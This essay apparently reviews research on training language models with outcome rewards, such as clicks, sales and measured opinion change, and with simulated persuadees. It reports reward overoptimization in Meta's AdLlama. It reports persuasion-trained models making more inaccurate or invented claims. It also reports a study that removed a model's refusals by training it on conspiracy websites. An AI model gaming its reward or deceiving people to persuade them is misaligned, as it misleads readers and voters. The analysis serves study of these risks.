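If training can tolerate a ranking that is wrong 30% of the time, the shop needs 15,000 people for each advertisement instead of 430,000. Some evidence from programming suggests that it can. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 simple Python problems. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed every test result in a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within one percentage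 point of what it achieved after training on correct results. Its score was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The samples were small, so the true losses could be larger.

Reversing a group's scores reverses the update. If this happens with probability q, the average update is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the correct one. At 30% noise, the average update still points the right way, at 40% of its normal strength.

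Noise in outcome rewards is probably harder to handle than noise that reverses whole groups of results, because different people see each text, so luck affects each text separately. Plesner and colleagues tested a similar kind of noise by reversing 10% of results one program at a time instead of one group at a time. The best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. They ran the program-by-program version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

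Training can also pool evidence from many texts. Suppose that appeals that name a particular child bring in slightly more money. A single pair of emails would not reveal this, but a model can learn it from thousands of them. A developer with plenty of texts and few readers therefore does better to show each text to a small number of people than to test a few texts thoroughly. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a related method that trains on pairs of advertisements and gives more weight to pairs whose difference in click-through rate is larger and more certain. The method produced significant gains in click-through rate on a large shopping platform.

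### What random noise costs

How slowly a model would learn depends on how informative the reward is. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Rate or Fate?* for a simplified case in which every answer is either good or bad and the reward is 1 or 0. They define J as the chance that a good answer receives a reward of 1 minus the chance that a bad one does. J is 1 if the reward is always correct and 0 if it is assigned by coin toss.

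In their analysis, the model improves whenever J is above zero and eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect rewards, so noise affects only how fast it gets there. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets steadily worse. Their experiments with a small model on Python problems showed the same switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

This looks favorable to outcome rewards, since a better advertisement only has to sell slightly more often than a worse one, but J can be extremely small. If the shop shows each advertisement to one person, the good one earns a reward 1.575% of the time and the bad one 1.5% of the time, so J is 0.00075. With these figures, and a model that writes good and bad advertisements equally often, Rad and colleagues' equation implies that learning is about 330 times slower than with a perfect check. The developer can't make up for this by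 taking larger steps, because they also magnify the random part of each update. Rad and colleagues' result describes average behavior, and in a real run with so weak a signal, chance could first move the model far in the wrong direction.

Rare outcomes cause another problem for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the common training method that both of these studies used. GRPO scores each text against others written for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 advertisements, the shop shows each to one person, and 1.5% of people buy. In 79% of groups nobody buys anything, so all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Most of the other groups have one buyer, and the advertisement that person saw scores nearly four standard deviations above the group's average, so training strongly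 reinforces it even if it was bad.

Because of the division, the errors also cancel less well than in the basic method. Plesner and colleagues note that different kinds of noise can leave the average reward the same and still produce different average updates. Most versions of GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a text and also breaks the simple relation between noise and update size. Showing each advertisement to thousands of people would avoid most of these difficulties, but at 15,000 people per advertisement, a group of 16 advertisements requires 240,000 people for a single prompt.

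Without the demand for significance, training on clicks therefore looks quite practical for a large platform, as does training on survey answers when the messages differ by several points. Training directly on purchases or donations remains expensive for almost everyone, and training on votes in a presidential election looks infeasible. The number of people needed also grows during training. Once the model's drafts differ half as much as they did at the start, each comparison needs four times as many people to be equally reliable.

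### Errors that do not average out

All of this assumes that the errors are random. Some researchers had gone further and claimed that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of mathematics problems from one of those studies. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed the correct ones, a model trained on the rest scored 8–10% lower than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

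Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples and trained models on both versions. The models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate.

Their findings don't really contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, who chose at random which results to reverse each time the model met a problem, so an error in one round was likely to disappear in the next. But a wrong answer in an answer key stays wrong, so the model gets a reward for the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the tests with AI models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a larger model as the judge and 0.704 with a small one, though they ran each setup only once and the judges differed in more than size.

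A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a check that wrongly rewards 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. One correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, which restores the right average. In tests on mathematics problems, models trained with such corrections performed nearly as well as those trained on error-free rewards. But Zhu and Kang found that methods of this kind didn't help when the errors depended on the question. The correction also doesn't help when the signal is very weak. In the one-viewer example above, it would divide by 0.00075, which amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

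Outcome rewards contain both random and systematic error. Random error, such as the effect of readers' passing moods, averages out over many readers. But if a misleading headline reliably gets clicks from people who then leave without buying, a reward based on clicks is too high every time, and a larger audience only means the model learns to write such headlines sooner.

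## Reward models trained on real clicks and real opinion change

A sender that can't test every new draft on thousands of readers can train a reward model on its past outcomes and use it to score every draft produced in training. The reward model always gives the same text the same score, so readers' moods no longer add noise to the scores. But its mistakes are just as consistent, so the writing model learns to produce more of whatever the reward model scores too highly.

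### Seven million pairs of advertisements

Meta used this approach for AdLlama, its model for writing Facebook advertisements. AdLlama works inside a tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best. Meta released the tool's first model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in November 2023. Meta trained it to imitate advertisements that a larger model had rewritten. A second version was also trained on examples by human contractors, but neither version was trained on clicks.

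Meta already had plenty of click data, because many advertisers were testing several wordings of the same advertisement. Jiang and colleagues collected English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times each. They paired texts from advertisements that were otherwise identical, with the same image, title and targeting, which gave about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as preferred. They then trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do with human preferences, and used it to train the model that writes the advertisements. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

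The researchers also tried a simpler reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly. It ranked similar texts less accurately, and for training a writing model the ranking matters more than the exact rate. The ranking was probably worse because wording has only a small effect on clicks. Among the advertisers in Meta's later experiment, past click-through rates averaged 2.7% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, while better wording raised the rate by about 0.2 points. A model that predicts raw rates can therefore reduce its errors most by learning the differences between types of advertiser, such as restaurants and estate agents.

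Comparing two texts in the same advertisement isolates the effect of the wording. If the advertisement's click-through rate is a + t, where a depends on the product, image and audience, and t on the text, then the difference between the two rates is (a + t₁) − (a + t₂) = t₁ − t₂.

On pairs it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the measured rates lowers this score. If two texts have true rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each appears 2,000 times, the better one has the higher measured rate only 64% of the time. A perfect reward model would then score 64%, and one that scored 57% would be identifying the better text about 75% of the time. The 75% is only an illustration, because many of Meta's texts had more than the minimum 2,000 impressions and some pairs must have differed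 more in their true rates.

Even a reward model that prefers the better text only 57% of the time is much more informative than one viewer's reaction. Rad and colleagues' measure J is the chance that a good text receives a reward minus the chance that a bad one does. If one person sees each of these two texts, J is 0.033 − 0.031, or 0.002. For the reward model, J is 0.57 − 0.43, or 0.14, which is 70 times as large, and no one has to see the texts during training. However, this comparison overstates the reward model's advantage, because its mistakes stay the same while a viewer's whims change from one impression to the next.

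### Two penalties and an early stop

Jiang and colleagues trained the writer to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

x is the advertiser's original text, y is the new version, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the word probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. The length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the new version. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties.

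The training program updated the writing model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The first penalty matters because the reward model was trained on advertisements written by people, and its scores become less reliable as the new text becomes less like those advertisements.

Even with the penalties, the advertisements became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, though training reliably raised the reward model's scores. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which the writer exploits imperfections in the reward model. They therefore chose a version of the writer from before the decline. To find one, they monitored the scores of a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and asked people to compare a small number of outputs.

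The second reward model is a sensible check, since two models trained on different data are less likely to make the same accidental mistakes. It can't detect a fault in the clicks, such as clicks on misleading offers, because both models were trained on clicks. The human comparisons might expose such offers, and they also gave ratings some influence on a model trained on outcomes.

### The 2024 experiment

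From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the second imitation model. AdLlama had started as that imitation model, so the experiment isolates the effect of the click-based training. The outcome was each advertiser's click-through rate across all the ads it created in those 10 weeks to get an immediate response, such as a click, purchase or donation.

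AdLlama's 6.7% gain in click-through rate, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the gain. Without adjusting for the advertisers' earlier results, the two groups' rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of 13%. The training therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

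The 6.7% also depends on how advertisers used the suggestions, so it doesn't measure the advantage of one AdLlama text over one text from the imitation model. Some advertisers ignored the suggestions, which would make the measured gain smaller. But advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), but not more advertisements. Since the delivery system favors whichever variation does best, having more of them could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better.

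Meta compared AdLlama only with an imitation model, so the experiment doesn't show whether AdLlama wrote better advertisements than people did, or than a more capable general model would have written with a good prompt. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks over purchases because conversion rate is "a far noisier metric". Their results cover clicks, impressions and the numbers of advertisements and variations, so they don't show whether the extra clicks led to purchases.

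Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in one round on historical data and did not feed the results of its own advertisements back into the reward model. They suggest doing so in future, which would let the model follow new trends and try formats missing from that data.

### Product titles on a shopping platform

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba, describes training a model to write product titles that get more clicks than the titles people had written. The researchers considered clicks too delayed and noisy to train a separate reward model, so they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of texts and adjusts the writing model directly to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other.

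The first attempt used 50,000 pairs of titles from live tests. In each pair, the preferred title was machine-written and had beaten the human title for the same product. The trained model's titles beat human ones only 42.1% of the time.

The researchers blamed unreliable pairs, since most products had few views even after two weeks of testing. To check this, they trained separate models on products with different numbers of views and tested each model on well-measured pairs.

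| Views of the product in training data | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 52.3% |
| 101–500 | 54.9% |
| More than 500 | 57.6% |

The way they chose pairs probably made the noise worse. They kept only machine-written titles that had won. With few views, a title that is no better than the human-written one still wins about half the time, so many of the winners may not have been better.

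They changed how they produced candidate titles, because sampling repeatedly from the same model had given them many near-duplicates. The new system finds successful titles for similar products and asks the model to copy the style of a different one each time. They also gave pairs different weights in training. A pair counts for more if the winner had a large lead in click-through rate, but its weight is halved unless the same title also won in a duplicate test with identical settings.

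The revised system has been in use since late 2024. Compared with human-written titles, it raised the click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. These gains are much smaller than AdLlama's, but the comparison was stricter. The increase in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers bought more. If sellers pay the platform for each click, revenue rises with clicks whether or not shoppers buy anything.

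Others have turned records of past outcomes into training data. Jiang and colleagues cite *Causal Alignment: Augmenting Language Models with A/B Tests* (Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, 2024) as earlier work on marketing emails, and count it among studies smaller than their own. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Singh and colleagues applied to 180 million promotional tweets. They paired similar tweets that the same author posted at about the same time but that received very different numbers of likes, which yielded 1.57 million pairs for training a small model. As with Meta's advertisements, the matching removes many differences unrelated to wording, but a like is an even weaker sign of a purchase than a click is.

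### Choosing replies by predicted opinion change

In a conversation, the outcome comes only at the end. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments exchanged about seven messages with a model on average, then answered the opinion questions once. If a participant's opinion moved 15 points, her answers don't show which messages persuaded her.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to estimate the value of individual replies. They used 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and British adults, covering 707 political issues. The reward model learned to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. From so many examples, it could learn which replies tend to come before large changes of opinion.

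The researchers then used the reward model in new conversations. At each of its turns, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each one, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, because the scores never changed the persuading model's parameters. Selection can only find the best of what the model already writes. If the persuasive effects of possible replies follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical reply, and the best of 20 about 1.9. These figures assume perfect scores. The real gain shrinks in proportion as the scores become less accurate, and it also shrinks if the candidates are similar to each other.

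The method worked well on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies added 2.3 percentage points to an average persuasion effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build a highly persuasive system. This seems a little overstated, since a version of GPT-4o selected every reply in their experiment.

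The gain was much smaller on frontier models, the most capable models from leading companies. Selecting replies made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.8 points in the next. The weighted average gain is 0.6 points, on top of an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. The estimates did not change between the July 2025 preprint and the version published in *Science* on December 4, 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

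A reward model might achieve more than this. In every conversation, the persuading model was told to use one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts. The reward model chose among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from a story to a list of facts when facts would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound.

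However, a simple instruction was about as effective as the reward model. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect by 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, which equals the reward model's gain on the open models and is more than three times its gain on the frontier models. Ordinary product updates can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers attribute to changes in OpenAI's later training. The reward model's gain added to the gain from instructions, so a campaign could use both, but the prompt alone would provide much of the benefit at almost no cost.

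The gain may also be short-lived. The study's one-month follow-up covered only conversations from before the reward model existed.

### Why copying successful conversations did not help

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no reward. It added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining it with the reward model brought no extra benefit.

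Selecting training conversations by how far each person's opinion moved also selects for people who were easy to persuade. Someone who has never thought about a policy may move 30 points after an ordinary argument, while a committed opponent may move only 3 after an excellent one. Imitation training copies the ordinary argument and leaves out the excellent one. A reward model learns from failures as well as successes, and its input includes what the person has said, so it can partly adjust for how persuadable they seem.

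### More claims, and less accurate ones

The reward model's scores reflected only opinion change, so they did not penalize false claims. To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. In a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

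Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points and the number of claims rose by about one per conversation. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion. The reward model's effect on accuracy was small, but other ways of making models more persuasive also lowered it. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

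Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how large these effects could be when combined by selecting the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22 claims each instead of 6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

The false claims did not necessarily make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models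 persuade?*, an article from the UK government institute that took part in the study, offers a possible explanation. As a model adds claims to its replies, it may run out of reliable facts and start producing weaker material.

According to that explanation, accuracy falls because the reward favors quantity. A developer could subtract a penalty for inaccurate claims from the reward, as Meta did for length. The developer would then have to check claims throughout training, and the writing model might also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

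### When preference training added nothing

Dalmiere and colleagues used opinion change to update a model's parameters, which Hackenburg and colleagues had not done with their reward model. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a published Anthropic dataset that also records readers' agreement before and after each argument.

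The last stage was identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. For each claim, the researchers paired arguments whose measured changes in agreement differed by more than two points and counted the argument with the larger change as the winner. They then tested all the versions on 835 Americans, who read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation.

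| Text that participants read | Average change in agreement (the study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after also imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after also receiving preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues found a significant gain from imitation (p = 0.006) but no significant gain from preference optimization (p = 0.81). As they point out, preference optimization could still be useful. Their standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for its effect, so the true benefit could be more than three-quarters of the 0.076 gained from imitation.

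They propose several explanations for the null result. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the examples for imitation, so there may have been little left to learn. IPO also may not directly optimize the average change in attitude. Its formula supports this suggestion. For a winning argument w and a losing argument l, training minimizes

[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2τ)]²

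where π and π_ref are again the probabilities under the model in training and the starting model, and τ is a constant. The program therefore tries to give the winner the same lead, 1/(2τ), in every pair. The change in agreement decides which argument wins, but an argument that moved its reader enormously gets no more credit than one that barely qualified. Alibaba's weights for large and well-tested leads address exactly this problem.

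Two other features of the training could have contributed. The researchers chose the training settings by having another AI model judge whether the resulting text was coherent, not how persuasive it was, so they may have picked a version that training had changed very little. And if each measured change came from a single reader, as the description suggests, many arguments probably won only because their readers were easier to persuade.

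Different starting points may explain why the benefit from imitation seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and had instructions on how to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had last been trained on conspiracy websites, so examples of well-made arguments could easily improve it. Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment also calls for some caution because GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral text did, whereas a 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment.

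### The distance from mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with marked improvements in reasoning and problem-solving. The gains from outcomes have so far been more modest.

| Study | How it used the outcomes | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Imitation model | 6.7% more clicks per impression |
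| *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation* | Direct preference optimization on weighted pairs | Human-written titles | 1.1% more clicks per view |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | Reward model to select replies | Same models without selection | 2.3 points on 7.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, frontier models | Reward model to select replies | Same models without selection | 0.6 points on 9.8 |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Identity preference optimization | Same model before that stage | None detected |

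Gains in click-through rate are hard to compare with scores in mathematics. A model can in principle solve every problem in a test, but no wording will make every Facebook user click, and nobody knows the highest possible click-through rate. A 6.7% gain might therefore be a small part of what is achievable or most of it. It can also be worth a lot of money on a platform as large as Facebook, where Jiang and colleagues say even small increases are usually difficult to obtain.

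In mathematics, a correct answer stays correct however unusual the reasoning behind it, so a model can keep improving against the same reward as long as it finds better ways to reach correct answers. AdLlama's reward model, by contrast, was useful only for text similar to the advertisements it had learned from. Past a certain point, its scores kept rising while the text got worse, and Meta had to stop training. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using their reward model only to select replies, which also limited how much they could gain.

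To go further, a developer would have to show people the new model's texts, record what they do, update the reward model and train again. AdLlama went through only one such round. If each round raised clicks by 6.7%, ten rounds would nearly double the click-through rate, which would be much more like the progress in mathematics and code. But later gains would probably be smaller as the drafts became more alike. Each round would also need new readers, unless another language model could stand in for them.

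## Simulated customers and voters as the source of reward

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person being persuaded and supplies the reward. It gives its opinion within seconds of every message, so rewards are frequent and prompt. It can also be reset to any point in a conversation, which a person cannot. Simulation is also inexpensive. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained and tested 24 versions of small models on simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, using about 75 hours of computing on single graphics processors, plus fees for the OpenAI models that played the audience. These advantages matter only if the simulation reacts to messages roughly as people do.

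### Rewarding a change in a simulated opinion

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to argue for controversial claims. The persuadee was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose prompt told it to start out opposed. After each of its turns, the researchers asked the persuadee how far it agreed with the claim, from 0 to 4. They also asked about the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The two answers give an agreement score between 0 and 1:

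S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A persuadee that answers 1 and 3 has a score of 0.25. If it answers 2 and 2 after the next message, its score is 0.5. The reward for that message is the change in S divided by the largest change possible in the same direction:

- if S rises, (S after − S before) / (1 − S before);
- if S falls, (S after − S before) / S before.

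Raising the persuadee's agreement from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore earns a reward of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 earns the maximum reward of 1. Han and colleagues chose this formula because they expect agreement to be harder to raise when it is already high.

Each message gets its own reward, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants gave their opinions only at the end of a conversation. But the training treats each message separately, so a question that sets up a later argument gets no credit for that argument's success.

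The full ToMAP system also gives the persuader a list of three likely objections and a prediction of how far the persuadee agrees with each. This information helped only after training. Giving it to an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the average shift in agreement from 8.4 points (out of 100) to 8.2. With reinforcement learning, the average shift was 14.7 points without the information and 19.2 with it.

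*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its reward on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a rational receiver. The receiver picks one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward is the value of that position to the sender minus the value the sender could expect before the message. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the sender and kept an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fixed as the receiver.

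Over three rounds of conversation, training increased the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. With a single message, the average shift went from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, produced a shift of 1.27 points over three rounds without this training.

Agreement in a conversation may not lead to action. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, tried to account for this by penalizing changes of mind. They used a dataset of 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. Some people in it agreed to donate and then didn't, and others did the reverse. Zeng and colleagues had a Mistral model play the donor and trained a program to choose among 27 persuasive strategies, with the reward

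0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

Simulated donors have no money, so three small models predicted agreement, donations and changes of mind from the text. Their predictions were weak, explaining 1.5%, 15.5% and 6.3% of the variation respectively. Adding the penalty reduced predicted changes of mind and slightly increased predicted donations, but the program may only have learned to get better scores from these models.

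The simulated donors were not always convincing either. In one published example, the model playing the donor asks the fundraiser, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The model seems to have switched to the fundraiser's role.

### Persuading other models

A persuader might learn only the quirks of the model it trained against. To check for this, Han and colleagues tested their persuaders on two models they had not trained against, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. The table shows the average shift in agreement, in points out of 100, across three collections of debate topics.

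| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3B, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

The Llama persuader became more effective against all three models. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader more persuasive to two of them but less persuasive to Phi-4, and the full ToMAP system only returned its persuasiveness with Phi-4 to about the starting level. Some of what the Qwen persuader learned was therefore specific to certain listeners.

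Training also made Cheng and You's sender more persuasive with other receiver models. The shift it produced over three rounds rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral receiver and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen receiver. Cheng and You reasonably conclude that the sender had not just learned to exploit the Llama receiver.

In the same results, measured persuasiveness depended heavily on the simulator. The untrained sender moved the Mistral receiver six times as far as the Llama one. DeepSeek-R1 beat the trained sender by 0.89 points with the Llama receiver but by only 0.14 with Mistral. A developer who used Mistral as the receiver would think the trained sender, a tiny model, was nearly as persuasive as DeepSeek-R1. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) similarly reports that the ranking of frontier models as persuaders changed with the simulator.

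Training on several kinds of listener may help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained on a mixture of listeners changed beliefs more on new cases than persuaders trained only on listeners that followed Bayes' rule. But the listeners were still language models, which learn from much of the same text and are then trained in similar ways to be helpful, so an argument could work on all of them and still fail with people.

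Both ToMAP and *Towards Strategic Persuasion* had people review simulated conversations, but neither tested persuasion on people. Han and colleagues asked experts to read 100 conversations and infer the persuadee's final opinion, and their inferences matched its stated opinion 78% of the time. Cheng and You had 45 people judge transcripts, and most of the receiver's changes of opinion were generally found reasonable. These checks suggest that the simulated reactions make sense to readers, but readers' own reactions to the same arguments could be quite different.

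### Competing for sales, votes and likes

El and Zou studied what else models learn when they compete for a simulated audience. In their sales contest, a model wrote two pitches for the same electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election contest, it wrote campaign statements based on a candidate's biography, and in the social media contest, it wrote posts about a news article. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

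GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience had chosen. Text feedback also trained them to predict the audience's comments, which might show why a message had won. Each contest had 1,024 training examples and another 1,024 for testing.

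The researchers then had the trained models compete against the originals. A model that hadn't improved would win 50% of the choices, so the table shows how far each win rate was above 50%, in percentage points. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Contest and model | Extra wins: rejection fine-tuning | Extra wins: text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged: rejection fine-tuning | Flagged: text feedback |
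|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Misleading content became more common in every row except the last. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the election contest also increased, from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's statements and from 23.0% to about 25% of Llama's. Posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

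El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise and a gain of 5.9 points. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

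The relative increases also sound larger than the absolute ones. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, about three more per thousand. And GPT-4o counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, even if it was true.

False details could win sales partly because the simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches when choosing, so they were unlikely to discover that a feature was invented. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. But persuasive success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts won more likes and contained less disinformation.

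El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Most of the gains were as large as before or larger. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The evidence is strongest for populism, which increased in every comparison and started from a much higher rate than misrepresentation.

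### From simulated people to real ones

El and Zou also tested one of their simulator-trained models, Llama trained with text feedback, on people. They showed online participants 49 pairs of product descriptions and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Simulated shoppers had chosen them 55.9% of the time.

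This is a close match, but it is limited evidence of transfer. Participants spent no money and could not decline both products, so their answers are closer to ratings than to purchases. Only 38 people gave valid answers, and El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.2, the result would fall from 3.8 standard errors above chance to about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance. El and Zou also didn't test the election or social media models on people.

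Broader evidence suggests that language models can predict how people respond to messages. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, then calculated the simulated effects. In the working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments were published, so memorization can't easily explain the result.

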